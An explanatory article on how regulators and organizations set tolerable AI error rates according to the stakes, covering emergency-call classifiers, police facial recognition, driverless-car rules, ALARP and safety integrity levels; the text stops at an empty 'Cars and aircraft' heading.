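# How organizations set tolerable AI error rates according to what is at stake

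## What an error threshold is and what it depends on

An error threshold is a limit on how often an artificial intelligence (AI) system may be wrong before the organization responsible for it has to change it, restrict it or stop using it. Legislators, regulators, standards bodies and the companies that build or use AI all set such limits, some as numbers and some as a general duty to be accurate enough. The limits are usually stricter when more is at stake, such as when a system's mistakes can injure people. Engineers set limits this way for machinery before anyone did so for AI. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508, for example, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels, each with its own band of permitted failure rates.

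The error rate is the share of a system's outputs that are wrong. Suppose a text classifier, a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, has an error rate of 2% per text. If someone uses it to file 5,000 holiday photos by their captions, 100 photos land in the wrong album, and the owner moves them or never notices. Now suppose an ambulance service uses the same classifier on transcripts of emergency calls, to identify cardiac arrests. Copenhagen's service takes about 130,000 emergency calls a year (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*), so the classifier would sort 2,600 of them wrongly. Some of these errors would send an ambulance crew to a person who has fainted. In other cases, nobody would tell the caller to start chest compressions on someone whose heart has stopped. Only about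 0.7% of the calls in that study concerned a cardiac arrest, so the classifier could miss every one of them without exceeding a 2% error rate.

Stakes also vary within a single profession. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, argues that lawyers should set reliability limits for each task, because the acceptable rate of invented citations differs between an exploratory research memo and a court brief.

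### From error to harm

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines an error in its entry *error* (2024) as a discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. This definition works for a thermometer but less well for a summary or a generated image, which has no single correct version. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) therefore defines accuracy as the probability of an "acceptable" response, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable.

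The choice of review standard can outweigh every other factor. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's consultation with a patient. The share of notes flagged as defective rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. The same notes would therefore meet a hospital's requirement of "fewer than 30% defective notes" under one standard and fall far short of it under the other.

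Many errors have no consequences. IEC 61508, as quoted by the OPC Foundation, an industrial data-exchange body, notes that errors do not necessarily result in a failure, which it defines as the point at which a unit can no longer do what its users require. The standard counts a failure as dangerous if it could put a safety system into a dangerous state or stop it from working, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates* explains. For AI, the practical equivalent is an error that can lead to harm in the use at hand, and "dangerous failure" has that meaning from here on. The photo sorter has almost no dangerous failures, while the emergency-call classifier has one every time it misses a cardiac arrest.

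An AI system's rate of harmful errors can be well below its overall error rate, as it was for Whisper, a widely used speech-recognition model. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which researchers used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on language disorders. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful in content, for instance because they perpetuated violence or implied a false authority. That is roughly one harmful invention in 260 transcripts. Whether such an invention injures anybody depends on where the transcript is used, such as in a medical record or a podcast archive.

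The terms for the rest of the chain come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards organizations wrote for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Severity is how bad the harm would be. The European Union's product-alert system grades severity in four categories. According to OPSS, the British product safety regulator, these run from injuries that first aid can treat to lasting damage to health or death. The ISO/IEC guide defines risk as the combination of a harm's severity and its probability, which depends on how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether the hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the damage.

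A human in the loop belongs to the last of these factors, and the Copenhagen study measured its effect. In a randomized trial, Blomberg and colleagues tested a model that analyses emergency calls live and can display a warning to the dispatcher. They showed the warning for some calls and suppressed it for others. Dispatchers recognized 93.1% of the cardiac arrests with the warning and 90.5% without it, a difference too small to rule out chance. Dispatchers caught most of the arrests the model had flagged even when they saw no warning, and a correct warning did not help if they ignored it. The model's own error rate was therefore a poor guide to the risk for patients.

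The ISO/IEC definition of harm leaves out much that matters for AI. For example, someone stopped by the police because of a false face match has not been injured or lost property. The EU's AI Act also counts damage to fundamental rights as harm, so it covers policing, schooling and public services.

### Rare cases and the two kinds of error

A system that answers yes or no can raise a false alarm (a false positive) or miss a real case (a false negative). Two figures measure how well it avoids these errors. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it finds, and specificity is the share of healthy or innocent cases it clears.

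The Copenhagen model processed 169,049 calls over 16 months, and a national registry confirmed that 1,110 of them were cardiac arrests. The table compares the model with the dispatchers and with a rule that answers "no arrest" to every call and so detects no arrests. Overall accuracy, the share of all calls classified correctly, is calculated from Blomberg and colleagues' counts and rates.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right | Overall accuracy |
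|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | 77.5% | 99.6% | 55.8% | about 99.5% |
| Machine learning model | 85.0% | 97.4% | 17.8% | about 97.3% |
| Always "no arrest" | 0% | 100% | no alarms | 99.3% |

On overall accuracy the useless rule beats the model by two percentage points, although the model finds more cardiac arrests than the professionals do. The formula shows why. If *p* is the share of calls that are true cases, then

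accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity.

Here *p* is 0.0066, so finding every arrest instead of none would raise the accuracy by about two thirds of a percentage point. An accuracy requirement for this system would in effect be a limit on false alarms.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, make the same point about melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They discuss an app advertised as "99.8%" accurate and observe that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well across the general population, since almost no moles are malignant. The news headline they cite makes a narrower claim of 99.8% accuracy "in ruling out cancer". If that means the share of all-clears that were correct, it is no more reassuring, because where melanoma is rare, nearly every all-clear is correct whatever the program does. A buyer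 also needs to know the app's sensitivity and what kind of patients the maker tested it on.

Reporting both sensitivity and specificity does not settle which system is better. CMS's *MEDCAC meeting*, a document on how the US Medicare agency judges diagnostic tests, points out that a test with higher sensitivity is not unambiguously more accurate unless its specificity is at least as high. The Copenhagen model was more sensitive than the dispatchers but less specific. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if the dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognized 54 more cardiac arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each additional arrest. That may well be worthwhile for a 2.7% increase in emergency dispatches, but deciding so requires a judgement about lives and resources that the performance figures don't include. One could build that judgement into the score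 by multiplying each missed case by a penalty factor. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object that the factor assumes a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute.

### Rates need a unit

An error rate of 0.1% per decision produces one error a year in an office that makes 1,000 decisions annually, and 100,000 in a service that makes 100 million. A person facing a single decision has the same chance of an error in both, but a regulator responsible for the total has far more errors to answer for in the second. Organizations therefore need to state a threshold's unit and, if the total matters, the expected number of decisions.

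Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, show how easily estimates of the total number of errors can go wrong. The start-up Oumi checked 4,326 searches for the New York Times and found 91% of the answers correct with the newer of two Google models. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* converted the remaining 9% into millions of wrong answers an hour, and reported Google's reply that the study had "serious holes". Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, estimated 225 billion false or misleading summaries a year, based on more than 5 trillion searches. Since 9% of 5 trillion is 450 billion, that estimate holds only if about half of all searches produce a summary. It also assumes that everyday searches go wrong as often as the questions in SimpleQA, the standard test that Oumi used.

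That second assumption is riskier because an error rate applies only to inputs like those it was measured on. Whisper invented text in about 1% of the AphasiaBank transcripts. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarizes research in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. A company that transcribes long calls with a lot of silence should expect a rate above 1%.

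The results of a single deployment can yield two correct error rates. London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. In Croydon on 9 January 2026, the system processed an estimated 7,720 faces and raised nine alerts, one of them false, according to the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The force recorded a false alert rate of 0.01%, which is the rate per face. The rate per alert was 11%. The rate per face is more useful to a passer-by who wants to know how likely a wrongful stop is, while the rate per alert is more useful to an officer deciding how much to trust an alert.

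### Acceptance threshold and operating cut-off

People use "threshold" for two different numbers. The acceptance threshold is the worst performance at which an organization may release a system or keep it in use. The operating cut-off is the score at which a running system acts on a particular case. In Copenhagen, the system could issue a warning once the model's estimated probability of cardiac arrest rose above a preset cut-off.

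*IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, from Immigration Enforcement, the British authority that pursues people under deportation orders, contains both an acceptance threshold and an operating cut-off. The acceptance threshold is that false alerts should not exceed 0.1% of the people who pass the cameras. The operating cut-off, which the policy calls the "Threshold", is a similarity score of 0.64. The software scores each comparison of two faces and raises an alert if the score is 0.64 or above.

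The cut-off affects whether the system meets the limit, but more than one cut-off can meet it. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the police software with volunteers in real crowds. At a cut-off of 0.60, the system recognized 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With a list of 10,000 images, it raised false alerts for 0.017% of the people who were not on it, about a sixth of the 0.1% limit. Immigration Enforcement nevertheless chose 0.64, where the laboratory recorded no false alerts. The limit is loose. If it had applied to the Croydon deployment, it would have allowed seven false alerts on a day when the system raised nine alerts in total. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts in more than three million faces over a year, a rate far below the limit. Officers spoke to six of the ten people, each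 for under five minutes, and arrested none.

An organization can also change a cut-off when the stakes change. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Metropolitan Police's work on facial recognition, suggested in 2024 that officers might lower it during a terrorist attack to improve the chance of finding a suspect. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*, which reported her remarks, added that no law or formal policy required a particular setting. At the lower settings of 0.58 and 0.56, the National Physical Laboratory found more false matches, and the system wrongly suggested Black people more often than people of other ethnicities.

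Different bodies control the two numbers. Legislators tend to state the acceptance threshold in words. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" of high-risk systems but gives no figure, so the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, has to choose the measures and justify the result. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the provider may also assess its own compliance in most cases. Standards bodies can do part of this work. ISO/IEC asks each drafting committee to decide whether to assess the risk of known hazards itself or leave that to the manufacturer. Some regulators rule on individual products.

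The deployer, the party that uses the system, often sets the operating cut-off and sometimes the acceptance threshold too. Immigration Enforcement's own senior responsible officer, for example, endorsed its 0.1% limit. A court may then review the deployer's rules. Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, said that the London system had wrongly identified him as a suspect in February 2024. He and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy, arguing that officers could use the technology arbitrarily or in a discriminatory way. In April 2026 the court found that the policy complied with human rights law, as Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026) reported.

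## How much risk is tolerable: fixed limits, reasonable effort and the human benchmark

Every acceptance threshold rests on a judgement that some harm is worth accepting. When Immigration Enforcement adopted a 0.1% limit on false alerts, it accepted that its cameras would wrongly flag a few passers-by in return for finding the people it was looking for. A risk is tolerable if an authority or organization accepts it in return for a benefit. Residual risk is what remains once all protective measures are in place.

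Safety regulators mostly use three rules to decide whether a residual risk is tolerable. A fixed limit caps the risk that anyone may face. The rule of reasonable effort requires an organization to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A comparison rule requires a new system to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. These rules can lead to different conclusions about the same machine. Driverless cars are a good example because they can kill people and because police have long recorded the crashes of the human drivers they replace.

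### Fixed limits

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives well-known limits for the yearly risk of death. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for all but exceptional groups of workers. For members of the public, who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society", the limit is 1 in 10,000. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable and usually asks for no further action. Risks between these limits are tolerable only if the organization keeps them as low as reasonably practicable.

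Fixed limits on risk are based on the premise that everyone has a right to a minimum level of protection, however much other people would gain from withdrawing it. A steelworks could not justify exposing its welders to a yearly death risk of 1 in 500 by pointing to the benefits of cheap steel.

HSE concedes that in practice "these limits rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming and forestry, 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. The limits came from the activities that are hardest to control, and most British industries do much better.

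In the late 1990s, fires, explosions and carbon monoxide from domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below even the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords skipped cheap safety checks and their tenants, many of them young, faced a higher risk than everyone else. A fixed limit protects individuals only if somebody works out the risk for the most exposed group separately from the national average.

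Critics object that regulators who try to protect the most exposed person end up planning for unrealistic worst cases, which exaggerates risks and wastes money. HSE responds by using the limits only as an outer boundary and weighing costs and benefits within it. That seems right, although the limits then settle few real decisions. They also cover only deaths, so they don't help decide how many people a face-recognition system may wrongly flag.

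### Reasonable effort

British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, a standard that engineers call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, as HSE explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. According to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, inspectors can usually refer to established good practice instead of calculating, and they use formal methods for high hazards and for complex or novel situations. Many uses of AI are novel, so calculation matters more for them.

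HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year and will run for 25 years, so the chance of an explosion during its life is 1 in 4,000. It multiplies that chance by the number of casualties and by the money value that HSE puts on preventing each one, in 2003 prices.

| Harm | People | Value per person | Expected benefit of removing the risk |
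|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would stop there and reject any measure that costs more than £9,283. Under the gross disproportion test, the company has to multiply the benefit by a disproportion factor:

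largest reasonable cost = disproportion factor × expected benefit.

HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in this case, which puts the largest reasonable cost at about £93,000. The company would therefore have to buy a £60,000 safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though it costs more than six times the expected benefit. It could probably refuse one that costs £200,000, but not with much confidence, because HSE warns that the inputs to such calculations can be wrong by a factor of three or more. If explosions were three times as likely as the company thought, the limit would be about £278,000 and the company would have to buy the £200,000 safeguard too.

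The factor depends on the stakes. HSE has no formula for it, but its nuclear inspectors start from up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Higher stakes therefore raise the spending limit by increasing both the expected harm and the factor.

Some lawyers think the word "grossly" should be dropped from the test. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, cites *Quantum v Baker*, in which the court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that requires only what is reasonably practicable. The *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, by the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, recommends replacing it with a test of what is proportionate to the risk. It also argues that the government, rather than each regulator, should define how much risk is tolerable. Ministers are acting on all of the taskforce's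 recommendations and expect to finish by the end of 2027, according to NEI Magazine's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

Defenders of the old test usually argue that nobody knows how often a rare accident will happen, so the person at risk should get the benefit of the doubt. That is a good argument for a plant that might explode once in 100,000 years, but a weaker one for an AI system that makes a million decisions a month, because its operator can measure the common errors directly and so faces much less uncertainty.

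ALARP is harder to apply to driverless cars, because delaying a safer car can lead to more deaths. Suppose a company has a car that would already halve road deaths, but delays it for a year to add another sensor. Human drivers would go on killing people during that year. HSE's checklist counts only the company's own costs, so the calculation would not count those deaths against the delay. HSE does consider such trade-offs when it makes policy, for instance when banning one solvent might push firms towards a more dangerous one. A regulator that applied ALARP to driverless cars would need to do the same, since the manufacturer has no reason to.

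### At least as good as before

French railway engineers call the comparison rule GAMAB, from *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). French law uses a close variant, GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*). A 2017 decree, quoted by the French guided-transport safety agency STRMTG, requires any new guided transport system, such as a metro line, to be at least as safe overall as existing ones for passengers, staff and third parties. France applies the same principle to automated road transport, and STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025) sets out a method for showing that a system meets it. The guide is not binding, but the agency treats following it as a sign of compliance, as STRMTG's *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)* explains.

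The word "overall" lets designers trade one risk against another. A driverless metro may introduce a new hazard at the platform edge if it removes a larger one in the cab. Nobody has to name an acceptable number of deaths either, because the rule is based on the assumption that people have accepted the existing number by living with it.

That assumption is doubtful for roads, where people may put up with the deaths because they have had no alternative. A comparison rule could preserve an old system's failings indefinitely. One response is to raise the standard as technology improves. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), which gives EU guidance on driverless cars, suggests that manufacturers tighten their criteria over time.

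It can also be unclear what the new system replaces. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest comparing a robotaxi with a taxi, a driverless shuttle with a bus and an automated lorry with a lorry. But a robotaxi service that is safer than every taxi in the city could still increase the risk to customers who used to take the train.

### What the rules for driverless cars require

The European Union's approval regulation for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), prohibits "unreasonable risk", which it defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers choose their own acceptance criteria but must take account of accident data where available, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

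A footnote to point 7.1.1 of Annex II gives an "indicative" figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, which is one death in 10 million hours, or in about 1,140 years of continuous driving. People often quote this figure as the EU's safety limit, but it is not binding. The footnote says it "could be considered", and manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. Ciuffo and colleagues call the figure "merely one example". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which amended the rules in March 2026, left the footnote unchanged.

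Comparing 10⁻⁷ with HSE's limits helps show whether it is strict. Someone who rides in such a car for an hour a day would face a yearly risk of death of at most 1 in 27,000, and the true figure would be lower because the EU rate also includes people killed outside the car. A risk of 1 in 27,000 is within HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public but well above 1 in a million, so under the British approach the manufacturer would still have to look for reasonable improvements.

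The European Commission's regulation is more exact about particular traffic situations. If another vehicle cuts in, the driverless car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least

*v* / 2*β* + *ρ* + *τ* / 2,

where *v* is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, *β* its maximum braking (6 m/s²), *ρ* the time it needs to start braking (0.1 seconds) and *τ* the time it takes to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 60 km/h this comes to 1.64 seconds. A vehicle with standing passengers cannot brake as hard without throwing them over, so it gets 3.63 seconds.

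Some collisions below these times are unavoidable and form part of the residual risk. Ciuffo and colleagues describe how a manufacturer can estimate this risk by simulating many scenarios and weighting each by how often it occurs on real roads. The manufacturer can then compare the combined risk with the chosen limit. Engineers turn such a limit into permitted failure rates for individual parts in a separate step.

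The 2026 amendment set a tougher standard for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. The European Commission requires these cars to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. Requirements depend on what is achievable as well as on what is at stake. A bump in a car park usually does less harm than a crash on a main road, but the standard is stricter because a slow car can nearly always stop in time.

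On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185, the first international rules for fully driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Its central requirement is that a car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, 2026).

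The manufacturer shows this mainly through a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. It must also have an audited safety management system and monitor its cars on the road. A co-chair of the working group told delegates that the rules rely more on these measures than on strict pass/fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum.

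The regulation is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months from then to object. The draft fails if more than a fifth of the participating countries do so. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month.

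### Which human counts

"As safe as a human driver" can mean several things. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk refers to manually driven vehicles in general, and their crash records include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. The UN uses a competent and careful driver as its benchmark, which excludes those people.

The difference can be large. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired drivers account for 2% of the hours driven but cause 30% of the deaths. The death rate among the remaining drivers is then 0.70 / 0.98, or about 71%, of the overall rate. A limit of 10⁻⁷ based on all drivers would fall to about 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ if the benchmark were a sober driver. Ciuffo and colleagues point out that the EU's figure comes from aggregate accident data of this kind, and suggest that manufacturers could compensate by choosing a stricter threshold.

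Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has compared its software with a simulated human driver who is sober and never looks away. In 2022 its researchers John Scanlon and colleagues reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put each of the two in the place of the driver who had to react. The simulated human avoided 62.5% of the collisions and the software avoided 75%. The real drivers had avoided none, so most of the software's advantage disappears when the human is paying attention. The sample was small and Waymo was testing its own product, but the result suggests that the choice of human driver can affect the comparison more than the quality of the car does.

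UN officials have not settled the question. A proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply it, allowing for national differences, and no single approach would count as better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the standard using different benchmark drivers, and the approval authority would have to notice if one of them had set its benchmark too low.

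Nobody seems to propose that self-driving cars must at least match the best human driver. That standard would keep cars off the road that are safer than nearly everyone now driving. Requiring AI to match the best human is more tempting in medicine, because a hospital can sometimes send a difficult scan to its best specialist, whereas a city cannot give every commuter a professional driver.

A human supervising an automated system is another possible benchmark, but probably a poor one. *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, from the European road-safety campaign group ETSC, argues that drivers pay less attention as the system they are watching becomes more capable. If so, a driverless car could outperform a supervised one because the supervisor had stopped watching. The Copenhagen dispatchers in the previous section were in a better position because they handled the calls themselves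 and the model only added a warning.

### How driverless cars compare so far

Waymo has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company analyzed 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel through January 2025. They took the cars' crashes from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator. The human crash rates came from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched to the same places, types of road and types of vehicle.

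Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with a reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reductions were in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). The researchers found no significant increase in any of the 11 crash types they examined.

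A reduction of this size is probably real, even though Waymo employees did the analysis and human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. But the study compares the cars with the average driver in those cities, not with the competent and careful one. It also covers too few miles to show whether the cars meet the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 56.7 million miles take about 2.8 million hours. A fleet that exactly met the EU figure would cause 0.28 deaths in that time, so even a fleet three times as dangerous would have a good chance of causing none.

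### Whether people accept fewer errors from machines

If the public holds machines to a higher standard than people, AI that only matches human performance may not be accepted. After a Danish hospital's new AI program for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis misclassified a patient for the first time, the team wondered how many errors would be acceptable. Anders Lenskjold and colleagues surveyed employees of the radiology department and reported in 2023 that, on average, they would accept an error rate of 11.3% from a human and 6.8% from AI.

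The gap was wider in a survey about road deaths. For a 2019 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, with some answering for self-driving vehicles and others for human-driven ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. About half of the respondents would find a risk broadly acceptable only if it was a hundred times lower than that of current traffic.

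Together, the two surveys are weak evidence that people demand a larger safety margin from machines when more is at stake. The stakes did differ, since arthritis of the knee is rarely urgent and a car crash can kill, but so did the samples and the questions. One group worked in a single department that had just seen the program fail. Both surveys also asked about hypothetical rates, and what people say they would accept may differ from what they do once a service is cheap and familiar.

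The guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues allows manufacturers to take the public's low tolerance of driverless crashes into account, but a stricter standard can lead to more deaths. At the EU's indicative rate, human drivers would cause ten deaths in 100 million hours, and a driverless fleet that was twice as safe would cause five. A requirement to be five times as safe would keep that fleet off the road, and five more people would die. A regulator who imposes the stricter standard therefore needs a better reason than the public's dislike of deaths caused by machines.

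### When a better average is not enough

Some of the public's reluctance may be well founded. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Almost any human driver would have stayed put, but the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet. An investigation that Cruise commissioned found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

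In a comparison of crash rates, this counts as one injury crash. Whether a human could have made the same mistake makes no difference to the victim, and an authority that cares only about the number of injuries can ignore the question. But unfamiliar errors make past crash rates a less reliable guide to the future. Human drivers have been making the same mistakes for a century, and their overall crash rate changes slowly. Nobody has a comparable record of how driverless cars behave in situations their designers did not foresee. Rule-makers also face a difficulty, because the European Commission's regulation requires a car to aim for a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that brings it to a safe stop after an accident, and here a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk injured the victim further.

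An average can also improve while some people become worse off. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. A driverless fleet reduces occupant deaths to 20 but doubles pedestrian deaths to 40. Total deaths fall by 40%, which would satisfy a rule based only on the total, even though more pedestrians would die and they did not choose to ride in the cars. HSE's fixed limit would protect them only if their individual risk exceeded 1 in 10,000 a year. The EU rules offer some protection, since the European Commission prohibits manufacturers from ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside it. The available evidence is reassuring, as Kusano and colleagues also found significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

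At some settings, the facial recognition software used by British police wrongly suggested Black people as matches more often than other people, and an average over all passers-by would hide this. Anyone who relies on a human benchmark should therefore check it separately for each group that bears the risk.

The last difficulty is that all the cars in a fleet may run the same software, so one fault can affect them all at once. A fleet of 100,000 driverless taxis that each work ten hours a day would drive 365 million hours a year and, at the EU's indicative rate, cause about 36 deaths. If the errors are independent, as human errors mostly are, the yearly toll will usually be between 25 and 50. Suppose a second fleet of the same size causes no deaths for nine years, and then in the tenth a faulty update kills 365 people within days. Its average is the same, but few authorities would regard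 the two fleets as equally safe.

HSE treats large accidents separately for this reason. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements. It does not apply directly to a software fault whose victims are spread across a country. If a regulator applied it anyway, the fleet with the faulty update would exceed the limit by a factor of 500, even though its death rate per hour would look ordinary.

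Shared software also has an advantage, because one correction can repair every car, while no one can retrain 100,000 human drivers overnight. The benefit depends on finding the fault quickly. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that EU rules require manufacturers to notify the authorities of serious crashes without delay and to report, within a month, problems that need a remedy, but a month is a long time if every car has the same defect.

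A cruder safeguard is to limit the number of copies, as the EU did when it allowed no more than 1,500 registrations of each type of driverless vehicle per year. If each ran ten hours a day, 1,500 cars would cause about one death every two years at the indicative rate. The cap also limited the damage a shared defect could do before someone noticed it. In 2026 the European Commission judged the technology ready for larger numbers and began with valet parking, where the cars may not exceed 30 km/h.

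## Turning a tolerable accident rate into a permitted failure rate

A limit on deaths per hour applies to a whole car, aircraft or chemical plant. An engineer who designs one part, such as a fuel shutoff valve, needs to know how often that part may fail. Functional safety is the branch of engineering used to set that failure rate for equipment that must work correctly to prevent an accident. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, which committees have adapted for chemical plants, railways and nuclear power stations. The method works better for valves and relays than for software, and least well for neural networks.

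### Safety integrity levels

A team of designers, operators and safety specialists first lists the ways a plant could hurt people, and removes as many of these hazards as it can by changing the design. For each hazard that remains, the team estimates how often it will lead to a dangerous situation and how severe the harm would be. If the risk exceeds the tolerable level, the team adds a safety function, which detects the dangerous situation and makes the plant safe, for instance by shutting it down. The more the function has to reduce the risk, the higher its safety integrity level (SIL).

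IEC 61508 measures reliability differently for functions that act only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shut-off, and functions that work all the time, such as railway signalling. The automation engineer John O’Sullivan gives these limits:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
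| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A value on the boundary between two levels belongs to the lower level, so a function that fails exactly 1 time in 100 is SIL 1. In the hourly column, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous operation.

Using the wrong column can cause a large error. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 demands. If people need it once every few years, it meets the limit for SIL 2. If they need it ten times an hour, it fails about once every 100 hours, which is 1,000 times as often as even SIL 1 allows. Many AI systems make decisions constantly, so their failure rate can look much better per decision than per hour.

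### A worked example

A fuel depot will tolerate at most one fatal accident in 100,000 years (10⁻⁵ a year) from a particular tank overflowing. Deliveries would overfill the tank 0.5 times a year if nobody intervened, and the depot assumes that every overflow would kill someone. An alarm prompts the operator to close the valve, but this safeguard fails 1 time in 10. The depot wants to add an automatic shut-off and needs to know how reliable it must be.

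An accident happens only if a delivery goes wrong, the alarm fails to prevent the overflow and the shut-off fails too. The permitted failure probability is therefore

tolerable accidents per year / (hazardous events per year × chance that the alarm fails) = 10⁻⁵ / (0.5 × 0.1) = 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The shut-off may fail at most once in 5,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 3.

The result depends heavily on the estimates. If deliveries went wrong three times as often, the permitted probability would fall to about 7 × 10⁻⁵ and the depot would need SIL 4. If only one overflow in ten killed someone, the permitted probability would rise to 2 × 10⁻³ and SIL 2 would be enough.

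The calculation also assumes that the alarm and the shut-off fail independently. Suppose both rely on the same level sensor, which is stuck 1 in every 1,000 times the depot needs it. That fault alone would cause 0.5 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ fatal accidents a year, 50 times the tolerable rate, however good the shut-off valve is.

Teams that lack good figures can use a risk graph instead. They categorize the consequences, how often people are exposed, whether anyone could avoid the harm, and how likely the event is. The graph then gives the level. In O'Sullivan's version, some combinations are so serious that a single electronic system is not enough.

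### Cars and aircraft

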